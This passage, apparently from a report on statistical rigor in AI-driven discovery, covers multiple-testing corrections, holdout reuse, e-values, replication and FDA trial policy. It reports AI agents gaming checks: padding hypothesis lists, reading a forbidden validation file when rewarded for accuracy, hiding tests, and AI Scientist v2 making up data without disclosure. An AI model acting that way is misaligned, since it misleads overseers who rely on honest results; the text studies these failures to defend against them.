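The method yields more findings but has a weaker guarantee. The 5% is an average over many lists, and in the shuffled biological datasets described earlier, a few lists contained huge numbers of false findings. The method also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version, used earlier on the links between NHANES factors and depression, drops that requirement but would keep only one of the ten findings.

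An agent could also loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by padding its list of hypotheses. Adding ten obvious truths with tiny p-values would raise the threshold for the sixth-ranked original hypothesis from 0.03 to 0.04. The procedure would still control the false discovery rate across the whole list, but the false positives would be concentrated among the findings people care about.

### Gatekeeping in clinical trials

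Drug trials usually have a few hypotheses in a clear order of importance, and investigators can use that order instead of dividing the 5% equally. In the simplest form of gatekeeping, they test the main outcome at the full 5% level. If it is significant, they test the next hypothesis, also at 5%, and they stop at the first failure. The first false hypothesis in the sequence has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, and investigators test later ones only if it passes, so the chance of any false positive is at most 5%.

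Investigators can also split the error rate between tests, for instance using 4% for the test in all patients and 1% for the test in a subgroup. If one test succeeds, they can add its share to the other's.

If the plan had listed the ten hypotheses in the order of the table, gatekeeping would have kept six of them and still controlled the family-wise error rate. If the hypothesis with p = 0.2 had come first, gatekeeping would have kept none. In the PRAISE trial, requiring a significant result on the main outcome first (p = 0.31) would have blocked the claim that amlodipine saved lives in one subgroup.

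All of this depends on fixing the order of the tests beforehand. An agent that sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and then declares that order would keep every result with a p-value below 0.05, the same as with no correction.

### Why an adaptive search breaks them

Bonferroni and Holm require the number of tests, which isn't known in advance if an agent keeps testing until it finds something. Benjamini–Hochberg requires every p-value before it can declare any of them significant, but an agent has to choose its next step after each result.

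Counting the tests afterwards doesn't solve the problem either, because each test may depend on the results of earlier ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed this with 20,000 simulated records of random noise, each with 10,000 variables and a yes/no label. Half the records were training data and the other half were a holdout, which is data kept back for checking. An analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training half and kept those that showed a similar correlation in the holdout. The analyst then combined 500 of them into a predictor and checked its accuracy on the same holdout.

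The predictor seemed to be right over 63% of the time, although nothing can predict random labels more than 50% of the time. With 10,000 holdout records, 63% is about 26 standard errors above 50%, so the result would remain highly significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 10,001 looks at the holdout. Each of the predictor's 500 variables had passed its check partly by luck, and the effects of that luck added up when the combined predictor was tested on the same data.

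A valid correction must cover every predictor the analyst might have built if the holdout had given different answers. Twenty yes/no answers can form 2²⁰, or about a million, different sequences. Dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by a million would be safe, but almost no result would pass.

### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to let the agent explore one part of the data and test its chosen hypothesis once on the rest. If the records are independent, that test has its usual error rate no matter how many analyses the agent tried first.

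Splitting the data greatly reduces power. A study with 80% power has about 50% if the test uses only half the data. If the effect differs between two equal-sized subgroups by as much as the overall effect, the power to detect that difference falls from 29% to 17%. The agent also has less data to search, so it is less likely to find the right hypothesis.

The held-back data are fresh only for the first hypothesis tested on them. If it fails and the agent tests another on the same data, the agent has begun the kind of search that misled Dwork's analyst. Redrawing the random split until a hypothesis passes has the same effect. Testing each of ten hypotheses on its own tenth of the holdout is safe, but a test with 80% power on the whole holdout has only about 14% power on a tenth of it.

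### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a method, Thresholdout, that lets an agent check many results against the same holdout by limiting what each check reveals. The agent explores the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through a program. It submits a quantity, such as the share of correct predictions, and the program calculates it on both datasets. If the two values are close, the program returns the training value, which the agent already knew. If they are far apart, the agent has found a pattern peculiar to the training data. The program then returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

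The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual record. An agent that learns almost nothing about individual holdout records can't tailor its next hypothesis to them. The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer will be close to the truth until the budget runs out. The agent can ask an enormous number of questions, since only the ones where the two datasets disagree use up the budget.

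On the random data, Thresholdout's accuracy estimates were near the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 variables were truly related to the label, and the analyst could still build a good predictor.

The formal guarantee requires far more data than these experiments suggest. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions about percentages, every answer must be within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and the budget is ten disagreements. The formula in the proof then requires about 17 million holdout records. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. With a few thousand patients, Thresholdout is still a sensible precaution, but its formal guarantee is not useful.

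Their other method, SparseValidate, reduces the number of possible histories. The program reports only whether each result fails on the holdout, and it shuts down after a set number of failures. Twenty answers with at most two failures allow 211 histories instead of a million, so a threshold of about 0.0002 is enough for the next test. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes a yes/no mechanism, which can handle a wider class of hypotheses than Thresholdout. The agent learns whether a claim passed but doesn't get an estimate of the effect.

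### Spending and earning an error budget

Alpha-investing treats the error rate as money. The agent starts with a small budget, pays for each test and earns some back with each discovery. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a version called LORD, in which the threshold for test number t is

α(t) = γ(t) × W + (α − W) × [γ(t − s₁) + γ(t − s₂) + …].

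Here α is the target false discovery rate, W is the starting budget, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the positions of the earlier discoveries. The γ values are fixed in advance, get smaller and add up to 1. The first part of the formula spreads the starting budget over all future tests, and the second does the same with the reward from each discovery. The formula doesn't use the total number of tests, so the agent can stop or continue at any time.

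Suppose LORD is applied to the ten p-values from the table in order, with α = 0.05 and a starting budget of 0.025. The first threshold is 0.0013, so the p-value of 0.001 counts as a discovery. This raises the second threshold from 0.0003 to 0.0016, but the next p-value, 0.004, is still above it. The remaining p-values are all well above their thresholds, so LORD keeps one finding where Benjamini–Hochberg keeps six. If the p-values arrived in reverse order, LORD would keep none.

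The loss is smaller over long searches. Sargsyan simulated 2,000 tests in which 10% of the effects were real. Testing each at 0.05 found 64% of the real effects, but 41% of the findings were false. LORD found 29% of the real effects, and only 1.1% of its findings were false. Benjamini–Hochberg would have found about 40% of the real effects, but only after all 2,000 p-values were available.

LORD's guarantee requires valid p-values, and the p-values for effects that don't exist must be independent of the others. An agent that runs all its tests on one dataset and uses each result to choose the next test breaks that condition. Sargsyan therefore gives every hypothesis its own slice of the validation data, but this splitting again leaves less data for each test. Alpha-investing can handle an unknown number of tests, but it needs another method to provide fresh data for them.

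### E-values and POPPER

An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the effect doesn't exist. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If a researcher puts the whole payout into each next bet, the total after several bets is the product of the e-values, and it still averages at most 1. If the effect doesn't exist, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the researcher checks it after every bet and stops as soon as it looks good. Ordinary p-values don't have this guarantee, as Pocock's example of repeated tests in a growing trial showed.

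Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this into a system called POPPER. One agent breaks a broad hypothesis into smaller claims that can be tested with the data. It sees the names and descriptions of the columns and the earlier p-values, but not the data. A second agent runs each test and reports a p-value p, which the system converts into an e-value of 0.5/√p. With the error rate set at 10%, POPPER accepts the hypothesis once the product of the e-values reaches 10.

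In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first test gave p = 1, which cut the total to 0.5. The next gave p = 0.0088, an e-value of 5.3, and raised it to 2.67. A third attempt produced no p-value. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and took the total to 30.78, well past the threshold. (That figure is about what the formula gives if the failed attempt counts as p = 1.)

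The conversion allows this flexibility but loses a lot of evidence. A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach an e-value of 10, and about 0.0006 to reach 20.

Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false positive rate by shuffling the columns of their datasets and counting how often POPPER still accepted a hypothesis. The hypotheses came from DiscoveryBench, which collects them from published research, and from two sets about genes that regulate immune signals. The target rate was 10%.

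| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| No check that each test is relevant | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model | 23.0% | 78.0% | not reported |

The full version stayed close to the target and accepted between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. In a comparison with nine computational biologists, it had similar error rates and power and was almost ten times as fast. But the versions in the last two rows use the same e-values and do much worse, so e-values protect the user only if the agents also do their work correctly.

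The proof assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, every effect the agent tests for is absent too, which is often doubtful. One test in the ZAP70 example checked whether the gene's activity correlates with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. Both could be more active wherever there are more immune cells, even if neither regulates the other. Shuffling the columns destroys that kind of correlation as well, so the error rates in the table don't include the false discoveries it can cause. POPPER has a relevance checker to catch such tests, but it rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, compared with 77% for human raters.

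The proof also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data, which is uncertain for public gene datasets.

### Shuffling and searching again

Another approach is to treat the whole search as a single test. A researcher shuffles the treatment labels so that they are unrelated to the outcomes, reruns the entire search and records the best result. Doing this 199 times shows how strong the best result tends to be when there is nothing to find.

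If the treatment has no effect on anyone, the real labels are one more random arrangement. The best result from the real search is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the 200 best results, and it has a 5% chance of being in the top ten. This holds however adaptive the search is, because the agent has the same freedom in every search. If 12 of the 199 shuffled searches produce a best result at least as strong as the real one, the corrected p-value is (12 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.065.

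This correction also adjusts to how closely the tests are related. The best of 1,000 independent tests would have to be about 3.9 standard errors above zero to pass at the 5% level. For 1,000 near-copies of one test, about 1.6 would be enough, but Bonferroni would still require 3.9. The main drawback is computing time. Each run on shuffled data has to repeat everything that could influence the result, including the data cleaning and any advice from a human, because rerunning only the final regression does not account for the search. The agent must also have no memory of the real run.

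EMAC could do this with the CHAIN trial by repeatedly shuffling the labels that show which patients received FYTF-919, letting the agents write new rules each time, and counting how often the best subgroup had an odds ratio of at least 2.80.

Shuffling the treatment labels can mislead when testing subgroup claims, because it removes the drug's overall effect along with any differences in how patients respond to it. If the drug helps everyone equally, the search will still find a stronger result in the real data than in the shuffled data, even though no subgroup is special. The comparison should instead use data in which the treatment works equally well for everybody, and creating such data usually takes some modelling. *Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its search and calibration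 procedure kept false positives under control in simulated trials of this kind, though this doesn't guarantee the same result in other situations.

### Choosing a subgroup and testing it on the same data

Some newer methods avoid a fixed split by controlling which records the analyst sees at each stage, much as Lock Before Reveal does for a single average effect. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) starts with all the patients in a trial and gradually shrinks the group. The analyst first sees a small random sample and uses it to predict who benefits least, then removes those patients from the group, looks at their results, improves the prediction and cuts again. The patients still in the group remain hidden, so they are as good as a fresh sample from the people the group describes.

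At each stage the analyst can use part of the 5% to test whether the average benefit in the remaining group is above a chosen cut-off. The procedure stops at the first success. A failed test reveals a little about the hidden patients, and the later tests account for that. In a randomised experiment, the chance of reporting a group whose true average is at or below the cut-off is at most about 5%, even if the predictions come from a machine-learning model that nobody understands. An AI agent could do the cutting, provided that it cannot access the hidden records.

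Cheng and colleagues compared chiseling with other methods on an American survey that asked a random half of respondents about spending on "welfare" and the rest about "assistance to the poor". The second wording raises support by about 35 percentage points. They scored each method by the size of the group it found multiplied by how far the group's effect exceeded the cut-off. Chiseling's best score was 32% to 141% higher than the next-best valid method's. On all 36,501 responses, with a cut-off of 45 points, chiseling found a group of about 4% of respondents in which the difference was 50 points.

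With a cut-off of zero, chiseling shows only that the group it reports benefits on average, which would be true of any group if the treatment helped everyone equally. The survey result is more interesting because 45 points is well above the overall effect. Chiseling can't bring back people it has wrongly removed, and its basic version gives no precise estimate of the effect in the group it reports.

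A group's average result can be good even if some patients in it don't benefit. Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials*, want every kind of patient in the selected group to have an expected result above the target. No method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about how results vary between patients. One of their two methods assumes that the result rises or falls steadily with a measurement such as the level of a biomarker. It tests patients in order, starting with the most promising value, and stops at the first failure, so it is another form of gatekeeping. The other fits a standard regression model.

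They simulated trials to see what happens when the assumptions are wrong. Each method had to find patients at low risk of side effects, with an error rate that was supposed to be 10%. When the true pattern was irregular, the regression method wrongly included at least some patients in close to 100% of the large trials, although they were a very small share of the patients it selected. The other method coped with that pattern. When the true pattern was a curve that went up and then down, both methods had error rates far above 10%. An agent that picks a method for its power therefore also has to justify the assumption behind it, and the p-value won't show whether that assumption is justified.

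Both methods are designed for randomised trials. Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, work with data where nobody assigned the treatment. They pair treated people with similar untreated people and initially hide which person in each pair did better. The analyst sees only the size of the difference within each pair and uses it to define subgroups. The method then uses the hidden directions of the differences to test the subgroups, controlling the false discovery rate among them.

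This method also allows for some unmeasured confounding. The user chooses a number Γ, which limits how much the odds of treatment can differ between two matched people. With Γ = 2, the treated person could do better in up to two-thirds of the pairs even if the treatment had no effect.

Gui and colleagues applied this to the effect of college on earnings, using data on 670 graduates, each matched with two non-graduates. Of 25 subgroups, the Benjamini–Hochberg method kept ten at Γ = 2 and none at Γ = 2.5. The new method kept all 25 at both levels but none at Γ = 3. This is a large gain in power, but each test checks only whether college raised anyone's earnings in that subgroup, so keeping all 25 provides little evidence about who benefits most.

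### Making the agent pay for every test

An agent that controls the code can ignore any of these methods. Sargsyan proposes building the accounting into the software so that the agent can't bypass it. When the agent has a hypothesis to test, a surrounding program runs the test, calculates the LORD threshold, decides whether the result counts as a discovery and updates the budget. The agent's code never compares a p-value with 0.05. The program also fixes the statistical test, so the agent can't switch to a more lenient one.

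A second layer runs the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer that doesn't contain the validation file. Sargsyan tested this with code written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had been told exactly where the file was. When the prompt rewarded only high accuracy and told the model to use any validation data it could find, every working program read the file without the sandbox, and none could read it inside the sandbox. With an ordinary prompt, none of the 100 programs tried to read the file. Sargsyan built and tested the sandbox separately, and the main system does not yet use it.

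A computer-checked proof in the language Lean covers part of the error guarantee. When thresholds depend on earlier discoveries, full control of the false discovery rate still relies on an older pen-and-paper proof.

The budget limits false discoveries only if the p-values that go into it are valid. In one trial run, an agent proposed five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. The original test treated 30 overlapping subsets of the data as independent, and it gave three of the proposals p-values below 0.0001. All three passed the strict LORD thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave the same three proposals p-values between 0.125 and 1, and none passed. In simulations with no real improvement, the flawed test gave a significant result 37% of the time at the 5% level. The agent could also make an improvement look real by choosing a weak program to compare against, and Sargsyan's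 system doesn't check for that.

### What no correction repairs

Corrections account for chance but don't remove confounding. Rerunning the search on shuffled data can even make a confounded result look more secure. If healthier people take more vitamin C, shuffling the vitamin C levels breaks the link with health, so the association will be much stronger in the real data than in any shuffled version. Gui and colleagues' method is a partial exception, but the user has to choose Γ and can't tell from the data whether it is large enough.

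These corrections also don't catch measurement errors that favor one group. If doctors know who received a drug and rate those patients more generously, the difference will pass a Bonferroni correction, a test on fresh holdout data and a permutation test with a thousand shuffles. Double counting like that in Meta's experiments could also produce a false difference that passes all three if it affected one version of a product more than the other.

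Unlogged tests undermine any method that depends on the number of tests, unless the agent ran them on data not used in the final test. If the agent in the first example had run 200 tests but listed only ten, the Bonferroni threshold should have been 0.00025, and none of its findings would have passed.

A sandbox can prevent an agent from hiding tests, but a user can still run many agents and hide some of their reports. Suppose a user gives the same question to twenty agents, each with its own fresh data and one valid test at the 5% level, and deletes every report except the one with the strongest result. If the effect doesn't exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one agent will get a significant result, and that agent's log will be complete and correct.

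## What counts as replicating an AI-found result?

A correction can make it less likely that an agent's finding is a chance pattern, but the finding still rests on one dataset. To learn whether it holds elsewhere, someone has to test it on new data. But people use "replication" for several kinds of repetition, some of which use only the original data.

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

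For the agent that studied the minimum wage and reported job losses among teenagers, the easiest check is a reproduction, which means running its code again on the same data to see whether it gives the same estimate. This catches invented numbers and missing steps, but not mistakes in the code, because the rerun repeats them.

A robustness check uses the same data but changes the analysis, for instance by adjusting for other variables or handling incomplete records differently. Asking a new agent to analyze the same data is also a robustness check, because the agent makes its own analytic choices.

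A replication tests the same claim on new data, such as later years or states that the agent never saw.

| Can it catch… | Invented numbers | Fragile analytic choices | Chance patterns | Bias in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robustness check | Usually | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Replication with the same design | Usually | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Replication with a different design | Usually | Partly | Yes | Often |

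Some checks are only partly independent of the original result. A held-back part of the original dataset has its own chance errors, so it can expose a chance pattern, but the same people collected it in the same way. Likewise, the two NHANES papers that linked inflammation to diabetes used data from overlapping years.

### Why a hundred agreeing agents are not a replication

Suppose a treatment has no effect, but in one trial the treated patients did 9 points better by chance. The standard error from sampling patients is 4 points. A hundred agents analyse the trial, and because they make different choices, their estimates vary around 9 with a standard deviation of 1 point. Nearly all of them report a benefit of between 7 and 11 points. Someone who mistook these for a hundred separate trials would calculate a standard error of about 0.1 from their spread and be almost certain that the treatment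 works.

The correct standard error for the average of n agents is

√(4² + 1²/n),

because averaging reduces the differences between the agents but not the luck that they all share. It is 4.12 points with one agent, 4.00 with a hundred, and it can never fall below 4. If one agent analysed this trial and another analysed a second trial of the same size, the standard error of their average would be 2.9. A second dataset is therefore worth more here than any number of extra agents.

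Agents built on the same model also share the analytic habits described earlier. Using models from several companies removes some of those shared errors, but every model still analyzes data from the same patients, including those who did well by chance.

### What one replication does to the odds

In the earlier example, an agent tested 10,000 hypotheses and ended up with 50 true findings and 495 false ones. Suppose someone retests all 545 on new data with 80% power, and counts a finding as replicated only if the effect is in the direction the agent reported and is significant at a one-sided threshold of 2.5%. About 40 true findings and 12 false ones (495 × 0.025) pass, so the share that are true rises from 9% to 76%.

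The other rows show how much depends on the way people run the replication.

| Replication | True findings left | False findings left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| One test of each finding | 40 | 12 | 76% |
| A second test of those that passed | 32 | 0.3 | 99% |
| Up to three tests of each, where one success is enough | 50 | 36 | 58% |
| Best of 20 independent analyses of the new data | 50 at most | 197 | 20% at most |
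| One test of each, but 50 of the 495 come from a bias that recurs | 40 | 51 | 44% |

The fifth row shows that new data provide little protection if the agent may search them again, so the analysis has to be chosen before anyone opens the files. The last row assumes that a recurring bias looks just like a real effect and passes 80% of the time. Repeating the same study more times would not remove that bias.

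In the basic case, only 10 of the 493 findings that fail are real, so a failure is strong evidence against a finding from a search like this one. It would be weaker evidence against a hypothesis that was likely from the start.

Few teams can run 545 replications, but a team can start with the strongest results. About 19 of the findings would have a p-value of 0.001 or less, and 9 of those would be true. Testing only those 19 would leave about 7 true findings and almost no false ones, but the other 41 real effects would go untested.

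### Planning from an exaggerated estimate

Those figures assume 80% power, which the winner's curse makes harder to achieve. Each real effect in the example had 50% power in the original search, so its true size was 1.96 standard errors, exactly at the significance threshold. Only overestimates therefore became findings, and they averaged about 2.76 standard errors, or 41% above the true size.

A test has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. A team that believes the estimate of 2.76 will therefore plan a replication of almost the same size as the original study. The replication's real power would be about 51%, and raising it to 80% would take about twice the original sample. At 51% power, only 26 of the 50 true findings would pass instead of 40, and the team might wrongly abandon the rest.

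The problem is worse for subgroup claims. In the earlier example of a difference between two halves of a trial, the interaction test had 29% power. Significant estimates are then about 85% too large on average, and a replication whose sample size is based on a typical significant estimate has about 33% power. Reaching 80% power takes four times the original sample, which is roughly what PRAISE-2 had for its subgroup.

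### The two-trial convention in drug regulation

Drug regulators have had to decide how much repetition is enough. Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA traditionally took the plural to mean at least two successful trials. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit in one trial, but only a 0.06% chance of doing so in both of two trials.

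One larger trial with a significance threshold of one in 1,600 could protect against chance as well as two trials do, and it would need about a fifth fewer patients in total than two trials with 90% power each. The better argument for a second trial is that the first may have a flaw nobody has noticed. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026) warns that an exact repeat can share the original's biases, so two positive trials with different designs may be more persuasive. Its example is a diabetes drug tested once in patients who rely on diet and exercise, and once in patients who already take two or three other drugs.

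The FDA is nevertheless moving away from two trials. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" since 1997. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's biologics centre, and Marty Makary, then head of the agency, announced in February 2026 that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for new products.

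The June draft describes two main ways to qualify. In the first, the trial has strong support from related trials, such as trials of similar drugs or of the same drug in a closely related disease. In the second, the supporting evidence comes only from early-phase research, so the trial has to be highly persuasive by itself. The FDA expects such a trial to enrol a broad range of patients and measure something that matters to them, such as survival. Its other outcomes should support the main result, and its results should be largely consistent across important subgroups.

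The draft also makes the required significance level depend on the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. By the same arithmetic as for the agent's findings, with 80% power and the usual one-sided 2.5% threshold, a drug with a positive result is 97% likely to work if it had a 50% chance beforehand, but only 24% likely if it had a 1% chance.

It is unclear how settled this policy is. The comment period closed on 22 September, and the guidance is still a draft. As of 1 December, some analysts expected the FDA to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if they are "exceptionally compelling". In September, the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to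 Clinical Supply Leader.

I don't think the American change weakens the case for replicating AI findings. The single trial in the FDA's scheme is a test on new patients, with an analysis fixed in advance and earlier research behind it. A pattern that an agent found in old data hasn't yet been tested this way. The FDA also weighs every relevant trial, including those that found nothing, so a company can't run three and submit only the one that succeeded.

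### How genetics made a million tests reliable

Genetics is a useful precedent because its searches were once small and unreliable but are now enormous and reliable. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers typically picked a "candidate gene" with a plausible role in a disease and tested its variants in a few hundred people, often at the 5% significance level. Only six of 166 much-studied links replicated consistently.

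Some of these claims lasted a long time. Researchers had repeatedly linked 18 genes to depression, each with a proposed biological explanation, and hundreds of papers had built on those links. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues examined the genes in samples of up to 443,264 people and found that, as a group, they were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

The field then began to test variants across the whole genome without prior hypotheses. Because nearby variants tend to be inherited together, testing the common ones amounts to about a million independent tests. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives the standard significance threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸. Researchers also came to expect replication in new samples, with the same variant, a similar trait and an effect in the same direction.

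Suppose ten of the million variants have real effects, matching the earlier prior probability of one in 100,000. At the 5% level, the search would produce about 50,000 false findings. At 5 × 10⁻⁸, it would produce 0.05 on average, so even if a study detected only three of the ten real effects, about 98% of its findings would be true before any replication.

Real studies support this. In 2007, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium tested about 500,000 variants for links to seven diseases, with roughly 2,000 patients per disease and 3,000 shared controls. It found 24 signals at a slightly looser threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The consortium considered almost all of them genuine, based on earlier findings and the replications completed by then.

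For 80% power, a test at the stricter threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ needs only about five times as many people as a test at 0.05, even though it accounts for a million times as many tests. In practice, samples had to grow much more than that, mainly because the real effects turned out to be tiny.

A very large search can therefore be reliable, but geneticists had some advantages that an AI agent usually lacks. They knew the list of tests in advance and analysed every variant in much the same way, so few of their analysis choices could depend on the data. Genes are also largely free of confounding, although researchers still have to adjust for ancestry. In a health survey, confounding remains however strict the significance threshold is.

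### AI findings that went to the laboratory

Tests of AI-generated findings are still fairly rare outside fields where checking is quick and inexpensive. A computer can check a mathematical proof, whereas an experiment in biology is slow and expensive and may only partly answer the question. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings, but calls the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal", and anecdotal reports usually leave out failures.

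One exception is Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), which reports failures as well as successes. It describes a test in which two Claude models used existing design software to design small proteins that would bind to 15 target proteins. The models worked without scientific guidance after the first prompt. Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) bound to their target and 966 did not.

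The company's headline result, success against 14 of the 15 targets, is a weaker measure of the models than the rate per design, because a target counted as a success if any design bound to it. With 90 designs, even a method whose designs each had a 5% chance of binding would have a 99% chance of success against a target. The rate per design ranged from 0% to 90% across targets, with none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein confirmed to bind. Anthropic also left out a sixteenth target because it clumped and stuck to things indiscriminately, which made the results inconclusive.

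A rate of 27% is good for this field, where the company says 10% to 15% is typical. The comparison is rough because the typical figure comes from other campaigns with other targets. Most of the targets were also well-studied benchmarks, although the models had to check that their designs were original. Adaptyv and Anthropic have released the sequences and measurements so others can repeat the tests, and Anthropic plans more experiments to confirm the binding. The results cover only binding, an early step towards a drug.

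Each design was a prediction that a laboratory could prove wrong, and 966 were wrong even though the models had already screened the designs by computer. If Anthropic had published only its best design for each target, readers could not have known how many designs failed.

Anthropic's better-known biology result from September is harder to classify. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude agents search DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They cut nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One of the 20, found in viruses that infect bacteria, sat next to a long row of repeated DNA. Anthropic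 named it ART.

The laboratory work confirmed that the repeats are active and produce a set of distinct short RNAs, so they are unlikely to be a database error. But Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the system's function as still unknown. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but it is still only a hypothesis that ART's RNAs guide its enzyme in a similar way. One positive result also isn't enough to estimate how often the search's candidates fail.

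*AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, quotes a biologist who objected that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a different objection from an expert at the University of Copenhagen, who said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. That match supports the pattern only if the agents found ART without any influence from the team's research, in which case it also undermines the claim to be first.

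So the protein designs are the better example of tested AI predictions. The ART experiments support the claim that an unusual active system exists, but the claim about what it does hasn't been tested yet.

### When there is no second dataset

Sometimes nobody can collect new data soon enough to be useful. A disease may have only a few hundred known patients, or the question may concern a single financial crisis. New data can also accumulate too slowly to test predictions of monthly returns. In Liu's simulations, the strongest signal explained 1% of the variation. Testing such a signal on future returns with 80% power would take about 65 years.

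The FDA faces a version of this problem when a drug clearly saves lives in its first trial, because giving patients a placebo in a second trial would be unethical. It then looks for other kinds of support, such as records showing how short survival normally is without treatment, or laboratory work showing that the drug corrects the defect that causes the disease.

The same approach can help with an AI-found result, because a real pattern usually implies something else that other data can test. Suppose an agent finds that a local tax change reduced smoking in the one region that tried it. Cigarette sales should then have fallen there at about the same time, and hospital admissions for some smoking-related illnesses might have fallen later. Someone has to write these predictions down before looking at the data. Even if they all come true, they are supporting evidence and not a replication,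 since something else might have happened in that region at the same time.

Until there is new evidence, the wording of a claim should match the checks behind it. A result is reproducible if rerunning the code gives the same answer, and robust in that dataset if it also survives reasonable changes to the analysis. A finding from an open-ended search is still exploratory after both checks. If the whole search was fixed beforehand and its best result beat the results from shuffled data, researchers can call that result statistically significant after correction for the search, but it remains unreplicated.

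Often the most honest wording describes what happened, such as "In the CHAIN trial, patients with medium-sized haematomas did better on the drug than on the placebo." Saying "The drug helps patients with medium-sized haematomas" makes a claim about future patients, which the trial's data alone can't support after such a search.

Some claims don't need a second sample because they concern only the records at hand. For example, a complete set of trades is enough to determine whether trading in one fund grew over ten years. The answer still depends on whether the agent counted shares or dollars, so a reader would want a robustness check, but the growth can't be a fluke of sampling because the data include every trade.

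## What should an overseer demand before accepting an AI-found result?

An overseer is anyone who decides whether to act on an agent's finding, such as a journal editor, a research manager or the scientist who assigned the task. Overseers usually start with a finished paper, which shows little about how the agent reached its result. For example, reviewers passed most of the analyses by agents with opposite beliefs about immigration because each analysis looked reasonable on its own.

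### What a finished paper hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that write whole machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule sorts strings of coloured shapes, so that it could not have been in the models' training data. They looked for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks (standard test datasets), letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and selecting results after the fact.

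The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both produce several candidate experiments and then score them to choose which to develop or report. To test for selection after the fact, Luo and colleagues gave this scoring step five candidates, ranked in the same order on the training data and the test data. They then reversed the test scores, so the candidate with the best training results had the worst test result. The choices would have stayed the same if the scoring step had ignored the test scores, but The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training results in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%. A test score that has helped to choose a candidate is no longer a fair estimate of how well that candidate will do on new data.

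Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% or more in four of 20 runs. Anything much above 80% should have been impossible, because the researchers had randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. In those four runs, the system had made up new data or used only part of the data provided, and it sometimes didn't disclose this in its papers.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to look for each failure in 200 projects, half of which had it.

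| Failure | Caught from the paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

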